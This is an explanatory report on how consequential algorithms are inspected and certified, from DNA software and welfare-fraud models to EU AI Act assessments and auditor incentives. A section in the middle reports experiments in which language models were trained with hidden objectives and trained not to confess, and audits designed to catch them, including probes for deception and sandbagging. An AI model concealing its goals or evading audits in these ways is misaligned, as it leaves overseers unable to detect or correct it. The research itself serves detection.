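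The defence experts, including the engineer Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. FST compared DNA at 15 locations. At each one, the function added up the frequencies of the observed genetic variants in each of four reference populations. If the total for any population reached 97%, FST dropped the location from its calculation without reporting it. The dropped data could have helped the defendant.

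ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that soon after the laboratory began using FST in casework in 2011, it found a mathematical problem, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. The laboratory ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation study, and it did not tell the state commission that oversees forensic methods.

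Reading the code showed that the function could discard useful data, but not how often it did. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) measured this in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* by running the program on 439 DNA mixtures of known origin, with and without the function. The mixtures came from the laboratory's validation study, and the function dropped data from 104 of them (24%).

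The effect on the results was much smaller. Matthews and colleagues compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had contributed nothing to them. Of these 28,000 comparisons, about five changed from clearing an innocent person to implicating them, and about as many changed the other way. The team, which includes Adams and two defence lawyers, concludes that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people. But when they sorted the same comparisons by the laboratory's verbal labels, such as "limited" or "strong" support, about 70 changes favoured the innocent person and about 40 did not.

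The laboratory called Adams's criticisms stylistic and stood by FST. It may be right about the size of the error, but its defense is weaker on procedure. It changed how a program used in criminal cases calculated its results, and neither the commission that had approved the program nor the defendants knew.

The inspection did not establish a general right to inspect such software. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court criticised FST because its only developer was also its only user, which the court called "an invitation to bias" (New York Appellate Digest, 2020). But *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022), a commentary on the court's DNA rulings, points out that *Williams* did not hold FST's results inadmissible. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), the same court upheld a refusal to give a defendant the code of TrueAllele, a commercial rival to FST.

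### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists obtained the code and the trained machine-learning model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year, sometimes visiting their homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

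Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years assembling the material and published the results with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023 as "Inside the Suspicion Machine". According to the newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), it made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city also released the list of 315 inputs and its own evaluations. Over the following year, facing possible court action, it released the trained model.

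Rotterdam withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising it instead. When the reporters opened the file behind the charts, they found that the city had accidentally included the individual records, without names.

With the model and data, the reporters could run a matched-pair test on everyone in the training set at once. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to fall in that group as people with good Dutch.

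The reporters used the same method to separate the effect of having a child from the effects of other characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood. In a simple comparison, parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. When the reporters changed only whether a person had a child, the figure fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from the other characteristics.

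An assessor with a test version could have found much of this from outside, but the rest came from the files. Age was the model's most important input, and young people received higher scores, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. The city's code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city's own evaluation had found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud.

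But the reporters never received the labels recording who had broken the rules. They could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not whether women broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city had suspended the model in 2021, so most of the people ranked by the model learned how it worked only after it was no longer in use. Feathers (2023) calculates in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public waited six years from the model's introduction for a full account of it.

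### A language model with a hidden objective

Neither FST nor the Rotterdam model could have adjusted its behaviour to mislead an inspector, but a large language model might. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment in which teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team without access to the data. This is good evidence for inspection but weaker evidence for the tools, because access to the data may explain the difference.

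A larger follow-up found less benefit from looking inside the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

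| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus automatically generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus automatically generated raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. They made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and often lowered success on those with the strongest training against confessing.

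These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a useful tool or could not distinguish its signal from noise. A skilled person might do better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which covers a smaller exercise with one team and ten models, concluded that humans were still the best detectors. None of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data, which the weaker team in Anthropic's experiment had lacked.

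The most successful tools count as black-box, but they require the assessor to write the beginning of the model's reply or give it text outside the usual conversation format, which a customer's chat window doesn't allow. A buyer that can negotiate only query access should ask for both abilities.

### What interpretability can show an inspector

The Rotterdam model consists of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so a person with enough time could read them all. A large neural network is harder to inspect because it has no such questions. It turns each input into long series of numbers, called activations, and a single activation often contributes to several unrelated ideas. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how these computations produce a model's behaviour.

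The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether an answer is honest. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, such a probe will raise about ten false alarms for every deception it catches. Training a probe also requires examples already known to be deceptive, which an inspector may not have for an unfamiliar model.

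A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information without showing that the model uses it. If an inspector of the loan network trains a probe that predicts an applicant's race from the activations, the network may still calculate the score without using race. To find out, the inspector has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the score changes.

A negative result can also be useful. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might tell people what they want to hear about politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against political flattery than a collection of sample conversations. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the classifiers are designed, however, because a poor one would find nothing even if the information were there.

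Inspectors use probes to look for things they have already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help them find other things, by splitting activations into a much larger set of "features" that people can try to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), lists several ways sparse autoencoders fail. One feature may be duplicated or split into several, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

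Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and consider it unsettled whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures. The open problems they list include incomplete explanations, difficulty scaling up and vulnerability to deliberate manipulation. An inspector can use today's tools to test a specific suspicion about a large network, but not to certify that the network contains nothing harmful.

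Partial understanding can also make an inspector overconfident. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote audit reports using internal evidence. The reports cited the internal evidence more often, but they misused it more and were less well grounded. They could sound plausible even when the researchers had shuffled the evidence to make it invalid. Human auditors may be more careful, but readers who cannot check claims about activations have little protection against a careless auditor.

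### Protecting the vendor's secrets

A vendor with legitimate secrets can still allow an inspection if the assessor cannot easily copy them. Casper and colleagues describe a remote interface through which an assessor runs white-box analyses on the vendor's servers without copying the model. Some results could let an assessor reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests. In another version, the assessor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, uses them to write tests, and has those tests run on the real model and data.

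Lighthouse Reports used a similar arrangement in Amsterdam, which had developed its own model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed the tests, the city ran them, and the reporters received only totals. Over eight months, they obtained the error rates by group that they had lacked in Rotterdam.

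Those rates showed a failure that the code would not have. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city adjusted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the adjusted model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch citizens, and women than men, and the city shelved it.

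The arrangement depended on trust, since the city could have invented the totals. The reporters saw no sign of this, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An assessor who cannot run the tests could reduce the risk by watching staff run them, or by having a regulator repeat a sample of them.

Assessors can examine the most sensitive material on the vendor's premises, in a secure room with no outside connection. The usual precedent is nuclear inspection. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain items to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although someone would have to check the summaries.

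Confidentiality agreements give the vendor a legal remedy if an assessor reveals confidential information. Casper and colleagues argue that, with safeguards borrowed from financial auditing, assessors need not pose a greater risk of leaks than the vendor's employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. That seems right for trade secrets. But a stolen copy of a powerful model could cause harm that no lawsuit would repair, which is a good reason to keep the weights on the vendor's servers.

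A court can order an unwilling vendor to grant access, and a protective order lets the judge punish anyone who misuses the material. The conditions of access must still let the expert do the work, since an expert who can only scroll through code on a locked screen can't run any calculations. In a 2021 federal case involving TrueAllele, the *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) made three modest requests: the code on a computer with a full keyboard and mouse, everything needed to turn it into a working program, and permission to install analysis tools.

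### How inspections fail

The code an assessor receives can leave out most of what determines the results. In *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports explains that it could carry out only a partial audit before it had Rotterdam's model and training data. The code described how the city trained a model, but not what the model had learned.

The assessor may also inspect the wrong version. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the reporters had the 2020 and 2021 version. About 70% of its inputs matched those of the 2017–2018 model, so a person investigated in 2018 could draw only tentative conclusions from the results. Matthews and colleagues had to imitate the original FST by disabling the function added later, because nobody had published the original code.

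Even a small update to a large AI model may invalidate earlier results. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reports a proof that a model can pass every outside safety test and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. A contract should therefore specify which changes require a new inspection. Proving that the inspected version is the one in use is a separate task for certification.

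A vendor can also provide more code than an expert has time to read. Adams and Matthews put the effective reading rate at about 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, reading a program of 100,000 lines would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, before the expert had run anything. Analysis tools and knowing where to look both shorten the work. The history of changes is a good place to start. Adams found the word "bug" 101 times in a 46-page log for one component of TrueAllele, and the makers of STRmix, a rival program, had disclosed 14 coding faults that affected calculations in casework.

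Inspection can fail even when it finds a problem, if the inspector may not disclose it. In the Johnson case, the protective order barred the defence from sharing or discussing the code, and the public could read Adams's findings only with large parts blacked out. Johnson pleaded guilty and received a 28-month sentence. His lawyer told the judge that the criticism applied to every result FST had ever produced, but other defendants could not use the details. In October 2017, about 15 months after her original ruling, the judge lifted the order at ProPublica's request.

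Public agencies can similarly keep test results hidden. Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, obtained copies of government contracts that required validation tests of a fraud-detection product. When the group asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or objected that the results were proprietary.

Before the inspection, when neither side knows what the assessor will find, the vendor and assessor should agree on what the assessor may disclose. A confidentiality agreement can protect the code and still let the assessor publish the conclusions, describe any access the vendor refused, and report a serious fault to a regulator or to the people it has harmed.

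## Certifying an algorithm

Even a thorough inspection can help only the few people who had access. Certification is meant to help more people. One organisation examines a system, and hundreds of buyers who could not do so themselves rely on its statement. How far they can rely on it depends on what the certifier examined, which is often not what buyers assume.

### From a written requirement to a certificate

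Suppose the vendor of the CV screener wants to assure employers that first names don't affect its shortlists. An invented but fairly typical certification would go like this:

1. Someone writes a requirement that a test can settle. "The screener must be fair" would not do. "Swapping a typically male first name for a typically female one must not move an applicant on to or off the shortlist in more than 1% of cases" would.
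2. A laboratory tests the screener against the requirement. It submits 3,000 matched pairs of CVs, and the shortlist changes for 18 of them, or 0.6%. With that many pairs, a true rate above 1% is unlikely.
3. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the testing reviews the results and makes the decision.
4. The body issues a certificate with a stated scope, here version 4.2 of the screener, used on English-language CVs for office jobs.
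5. The body returns, perhaps once a year, to repeat some tests and see what the vendor has changed. Certifiers call this surveillance.

Before certification begins, an accreditation body should have examined the certifier and found it competent for this kind of work. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body, write in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. Accreditation covers specific activities, so a firm's accreditation to certify lifts is not evidence that it understands software.

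The requirement is where buyers most often go wrong. This one covers only first names, so the certified screener could still penalise career breaks.

### Declarations, certificates and what they cover

A vendor's declaration about its own product has some value because a regulator can punish a false one, but nobody outside the company has looked at the evidence. Vendors put the CE mark on many products sold in the EU, often on their own responsibility, so it is easy to misread as a sign of an outside check. Under the AI Act, if a notified body (an outside assessor that a government has approved for the purpose) assessed the system, its identification number follows the mark. A high-risk system with a CE mark and no number has normally had no outside check.

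A real outside certificate can also have less legal force than it appears to. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, offers to assess AI products against the AI Act, but according to its announcement on PresseBox, the certificate does not replace the vendor's legal declaration or entitle the vendor to use the CE mark. Jacobs and colleagues add that even a completed legal assessment does not protect a vendor from product liability.

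People also use the word "certified" for three different things, each with its own international standard for the certifier:

| What the certifier examines | Standard for the certifier | Example | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | ISO/IEC 17065 | Version 4.2 of the CV screener | Did this version meet the stated requirements? |
| A management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The vendor's procedures for building and monitoring AI | Does the company have suitable procedures, and does it follow them? |
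| A person | ISO/IEC 17024 | An auditor who specialises in AI | Did this person meet the entry conditions and pass the examination? |

A vendor with a certified management system and certified employees may have a product that no outsider has tested. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to stop clients from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, but a logo at the foot of a sales presentation can still lead buyers to think the product itself is certified.

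### Reading an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The certificate an employer is most likely to see is for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. Suppose the CV-screening vendor sends one with these invented details:

| Entry on the certificate | What the employer learns | What it should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Auditors compared the company's procedures with the standard | How well does the screener perform, and for whom? |
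| Scope: development and support of recruitment software, Dublin office | The audit covered the Dublin team's work | Did that team train the model, or did another office or a supplier? |
| Statement of Applicability, version 3 | The vendor has listed which of the standard's controls it applies | Which did it leave out, and why? |
| Valid from 2 March 2026 to 1 March 2029 | The certificate lasts three years if the yearly surveillance audits go well | What did the last audit find, and which version was on sale then? |
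| Certifier's name and accreditation mark | An accreditation body has assessed the certifier | Does the accreditation cover ISO/IEC 42001? |

The standard requires a company to assess how its AI could affect people, manage its data and monitor its systems in use. It does not set a maximum error rate or gap between groups. The company sets its own objectives, and the auditors check whether it pursues them. One vendor's screener might shortlist women at 95% of the rate for men and another's at 70%. Both vendors could hold the same certificate if they had measured the gap, recorded it and followed their own procedure for dealing with it. Auditors also work from samples, so they may have examined a different product instead of the screener.

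The certificate still has some value. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-off examination is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or nobody can understand it, so it matters how the company handles changes and surprises. A certified vendor should also be able to produce its test results, broken down by group, within days. If it can't, the employer has reason to doubt the certificate.

### Who checks the certifiers

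For about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, no published international standard specifically covered the bodies that certify companies against it. Those bodies worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all kinds of management systems.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. IEC (2025) specifies that this certification is a job for a third party. The standard is meant to give certifiers the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, offer or deploy AI (ISO, 2025). It includes competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the certification market is new, according to the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). A buyer holding a certificate from before July 2025 should ask whether the certifier has since adopted the new standard.

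An audit of a company's procedures does not test its product, however good the auditors are. Jacobs and colleagues write that a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess technical systems. Europe's association of accreditation bodies prefers the product standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for outside assessments under the AI Act, because those assessments cover a system's technical documentation as well as the company's quality management.

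### Which systems need an outside check in the EU

The AI Act requires every high-risk system to pass a "conformity assessment" before sale, but it often lets the vendor do the assessing.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring, exam scoring and the other listed uses apart from biometrics | The vendor |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The vendor, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise a notified body |
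| AI in regulated products, such as a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |

Separate rules apply to biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and a vendor that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers.

So the CV screener can reach 300 employers without the law requiring any outsider to examine it. The vendor reviews its own quality management and technical documentation once, and Jacobs and colleagues note that this procedure has no equivalent of the later surveillance a notified body would carry out. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because certifiers' experience lies in product safety. That worry was reasonable, but it leaves the vendor to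 judge a system whose errors hardly anyone else can see. Official summaries can obscure this point, as in *Notification*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, which reads as though every high-risk system needed a notified body.

Under the product route, AI that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product containing it already needs an outside assessment, and legislators mostly decided which products need one without AI in mind. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment, even when a fault could kill. Jacobs and colleagues point out that none of the high-risk requirements therefore apply to AI safety components in those devices, and they call for this gap to be corrected urgently.

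They also criticised the proposal that became this year's amending law. The original Act sometimes let an assessor examine a product without examining the company's quality management. The proposal would have fixed that, but in some cases it would have let the assessor examine the quality management without examining the AI. The adopted text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires both examinations and later surveillance. It also confirms that a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI.

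### Few notified bodies and one standard

Before a certifier becomes a notified body, an accreditation body normally confirms its competence, and a national authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first body accredited to certify biometric systems under the AI Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch authority. Neither accreditation by itself makes the company a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission must publish a current list of notified bodies and the activities each may perform, so buyers can check a certifier's status there.

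Medical devices are further behind. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that bodies might not start being designated under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess the devices before the rules apply in August 2028, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks. The amending law lets bodies already notified for medical devices assess AI in the meantime if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

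The standards are late too. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the organisations missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, EN 18286, and were still developing the rest. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a page from the organisations that wrote the standard, says it "changes everything". That overstates its scope, since EN 18286 covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. Vendors still have no harmonised standard for accuracy or training data quality. ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

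The two delays make each other worse. A biometrics vendor that cannot fully apply harmonised standards must go to a notified body, and the system lacks notified bodies.

### Proposals for stronger institutions

Several writers have proposed institutions that would do more than this patchwork. The most ambitious proposal is *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal law would cope badly with algorithms, because their harms are hard to detect and to trace to anyone. He wanted the United States to create a specialist federal agency instead. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by design, complexity and potential for harm, restrict how people use them, and keep the most dangerous off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. The comparison with drugs is apt in one respect, because drug approval rests on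 trials, and London would judge medical AI in much the same way.

A drug, however, is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas Epic's sepsis model needed very different cut-offs in different health systems, so approval based on a trial in one would have meant little in another. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell point out that, with the most capable models, it would also be difficult to define the product that the agency would approve, and that many organisations share in building and using it. Tutt's proposal is most persuasive for narrow tools with measurable outcomes, and the Food and Drug Administration already reviews many of those as medical devices.

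The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. He wanted independent review before an organisation builds a major system, while the system is running, and after a disaster. The transportation board cannot fine anyone or write regulations. Its influence comes from careful public reports, and a company may speak more freely to investigators who cannot punish it. But an algorithms board that waited for disasters would miss most of what goes wrong in hiring and lending, because wrongful rejections are harder to notice than plane crashes. It would need the power to collect data routinely.

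A private alternative is a laboratory modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. It wrote standards, tested samples and sent inspectors back to factories. Its mark spread because insurers had to pay for the fires, and because retailers and building inspectors came to expect it. A laboratory for algorithms could start work without new legislation and update its tests faster than a parliament could amend a law. But a CV screener that rejects good applicants costs insurers nothing unless somebody sues. The model would probably work best where insurers already cover the losses, as they do for medical negligence, and least well where the people harmed never find out about the harm.

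Gryz and Rojszczak (2021), in *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals*, argue that certification should serve much of the purpose the law now assigns to individual explanations. Their example is a song recommender that Gryz helped build for KKBOX, an Asian streaming service. The designers expanded the data to 185 features, many of which did not appear in the original records, and averaged the predictions of five algorithms. One resulting model contained more than 1,000 decision trees, each at least 16 levels deep. If a listener asked why the service recommended one song over another, the answer would refer to features they had never heard of. Because even song recommendations are this hard to explain, Gryz and Rojszczak see little hope of explaining more serious decisions to ordinary people in a meaningful way. They would have experts certify that a system follows proper standards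 and that its decisions are statistically reliable.

Certification would be voluntary. As an incentive, courts would presume that a certified system's decisions were correct, and anyone who challenged one would have to prove a malfunction. This presumption is the weakest part of the proposal. Gryz and Rojszczak say that certification would spare people the need for expertise in data analysis, but a borrower who was refused a loan could hardly prove a malfunction without both that expertise and access to the system.

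They also acknowledge other difficulties. Formal certification of software is slow and expensive. Certifying the code does not reveal whether someone has fed the model bad data, and certifying the process shows only that the vendor followed good practice. Certification also cannot tell applicants why the system reached this result and not the one they hoped for, which is what they are most likely to ask. A lender that is right about 95% of its applicants can still be wrong about the one who is complaining. Certification is therefore a good supplement to individual reasons but should not replace them.

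### Slot machines and voting machines

American regulators have certified software in two fields for decades. The Nevada Gaming Control Board approves slot machines. The federal Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems under a programme that is voluntary for states, though many require this certification or something similar.

| | Slot machines in Nevada | American voting systems |
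|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The board's own laboratory and registered private ones | Private laboratories that the commission has accredited |
| Do testers read the code? | Yes | Yes, and the laboratory builds the final program from the code it reviewed |
| How do regulators control changes? | The manufacturer needs approval before modifying a machine | The manufacturer submits changes, and their extent determines how much the laboratory retests |
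| How can officials check a machine in use? | Inspectors compare a digital fingerprint of its program with the approved one | Officials can compare fingerprints, and can check results against paper ballots |

The requirements are also concrete. A Nevada slot machine must be designed to pay back at least 75% of the money wagered, and its random selections must pass a standard statistical test.

Both systems have had failures. Ron Harris, a technician at the Nevada board in the early 1990s, altered the inspectors' testing program so that it secretly installed cheating code on the machines they checked. In 2007, researchers working for California found serious security flaws in voting systems that had already passed federal testing. The commission adopted its current voting guidelines in February 2021 but did not certify a system under them until 2025. Slow approval also discourages manufacturers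 from fixing flaws, because repairs must also be reviewed.

Where voters mark paper ballots, election officials can count a sample by hand and catch a wrong result even if the certified software was faulty. Most deployers have no comparable check, but an employer could create one by having recruiters read a random sample of the CVs that the screener ranked too low for anyone to see. Reading 100 of the 1,800 unread applications would take perhaps a day or two and would give the employer evidence that a certificate can't provide.

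In other respects, consequential algorithms are harder to certify than slot machines and voting systems. Testers can check a vote count against the correct total and a slot machine against its known odds, but nobody knows the correct ranking of 2,000 applicants. Slot machines and voting systems also run fixed programs between approvals, while many algorithm vendors retrain their models every few months.

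### How a certificate goes stale

A certificate describes a system as it was on the day someone examined it. The vendor may then retrain the model or replace a component, and the employer may change the cut-off. Many products also depend on another company's AI model, which that company can update without telling anyone. Even an unchanged system can become less accurate if the data it receives changes (data drift).

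The first defence is the version history. It should include the dates, changes and tests that a buyer should ask for anyway, and give each release a unique identifier. For each release, it should also list the training data, the settings, any components from other companies and the name of the person who approved it. The vendor also needs to know which customer used which version on which days, or nobody can tell whether the certificate covered a particular applicant.

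The contract or the certification scheme should then define what triggers a new test. For the CV screener, a sensible list might be:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New colours or wording on the recruiter's screen | Record the change |
| Different cut-off or shortlist length | Recalculate the results by group from stored scores |
| Retraining, or a new model from a supplier | Repeat the full set of tests |
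| New language, country or type of job | Test on CVs from the new setting |
| No change for a year | Repeat the tests on recent applications |
| Evidence of a serious fault | Investigate, and suspend the certificate if the fault is confirmed |

Small changes need care because their effects add up. If the rules require a new test only when accuracy falls by a full percentage point from one release to the next, ten updates that each lower accuracy by half a point will never trigger one, although together they lower it by five points. Vendors should therefore compare every release with the version the certifier examined, as well as with the previous release.

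Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after sale, its vendor can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes within that description do not count as substantial. The Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices. These plans sensibly avoid a fresh assessment every month, provided they set firm limits. For example, a plan could let the vendor retrain each quarter on the same kinds of records and release the new version only if it still catches at least 80% of sepsis cases in a fixed test. An assessor could enforce those limits, whereas a plan to "retrain periodically to improve performance" would permit almost anything.

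### Proving which version is running

Good records still leave the buyer trusting the vendor to run the version it certified. Several techniques reduce that trust, at very different costs.

The easiest way to confirm that a model in use is the one that was certified is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one of the model's weights gives a completely different hash. The certifier prints the hash on the certificate, and anyone who holds the file can check it in seconds or minutes. This works well when a user, such as a hospital, runs the software on its own machines. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could send the correct hash while using a different file.

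Replaying past decisions is a cheap way to get around this problem. The certifier keeps a copy of the certified model, picks logged decisions at random and checks that the copy gives the same outputs for the same inputs. As with tests for rare failures, a sample of 300 would probably expose another version that scored 1% of cases differently. The method requires complete logs and a model that always gives the same output for the same input, which scorecards and decision trees normally do but large language models often don't.

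Hardware attestation provides evidence while the system is running. Some processors can isolate a program, calculate a hash of what they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A buyer can check the signature remotely. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The vendor needs recent hardware and engineers who can set it up, and the buyer has to trust the chip maker. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from current Intel and AMD systems. Their attack, called TEE.fail, used equipment costing under $1,000. This weakness matters more here than in most uses of attestation, because the vendor under scrutiny may well own the server.

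With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the certified model, then proves mathematically that a particular output came from that model, without revealing its weights or depending on special hardware. This is already practical for small models. Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could prove the accuracy of a decision tree with about 1,000 nodes on 5,000 test cases in roughly four minutes. Large models require much more computation. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models. Faster methods have followed, but proving every answer from a large commercial model would still take a great deal of computation. A vendor could instead prove a random sample, if the assessor chooses the sample after the vendor has committed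 to its answers.

Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. It would not reveal that someone entered the wrong income, that a loan officer overrode the score, or that the lender sent some applicants through another program. For the CV screener, a hash on the certificate and a yearly replay of a few hundred logged decisions would probably be enough. The more expensive methods make more sense when a vendor won't let the certifier keep a copy of its model and the stakes justify them.

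## Making sure the assessor is independent and competent

Tests, inspections and certificates all rely on an assessor's judgement, and the company being assessed usually has a lot of influence over the assessor. It chooses and pays the assessor, decides which product and questions the assessment will cover, and often decides whether anyone else may read the report. An assessor who fails the product can expect to lose the client, and perhaps other clients who hear about it.

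Suppose vendors submit 1,000 systems for assessment and 200 of them have a serious defect. A careful assessor passes 760 of the 800 sound systems (95%) and 60 of the 200 defective ones (30%), so about 7% of the systems that pass are defective. A lenient assessor passes the same share of sound systems but 160 of the defective ones (80%), so about 17% of the systems that pass are defective. Choosing a system with the lenient assessor's certificate therefore only slightly reduces a buyer's risk of getting a defective one, which would be 20% if the buyer ignored certificates and picked at random. Yet the lenient assessor still fails 80 systems and can cite that number as proof of rigour.

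An assessor may pass bad products to keep clients, or may be honest but not know how to find the defects. The effect on the buyer is the same, so buyers need assessors who are both independent and competent. Many of the proposed remedies address only one of these.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

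Gujarat's rules contained much of what people now propose for auditors of algorithms. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

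The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
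4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to do so. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

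Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings do little if an auditor still profits from a reputation for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover honest work. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

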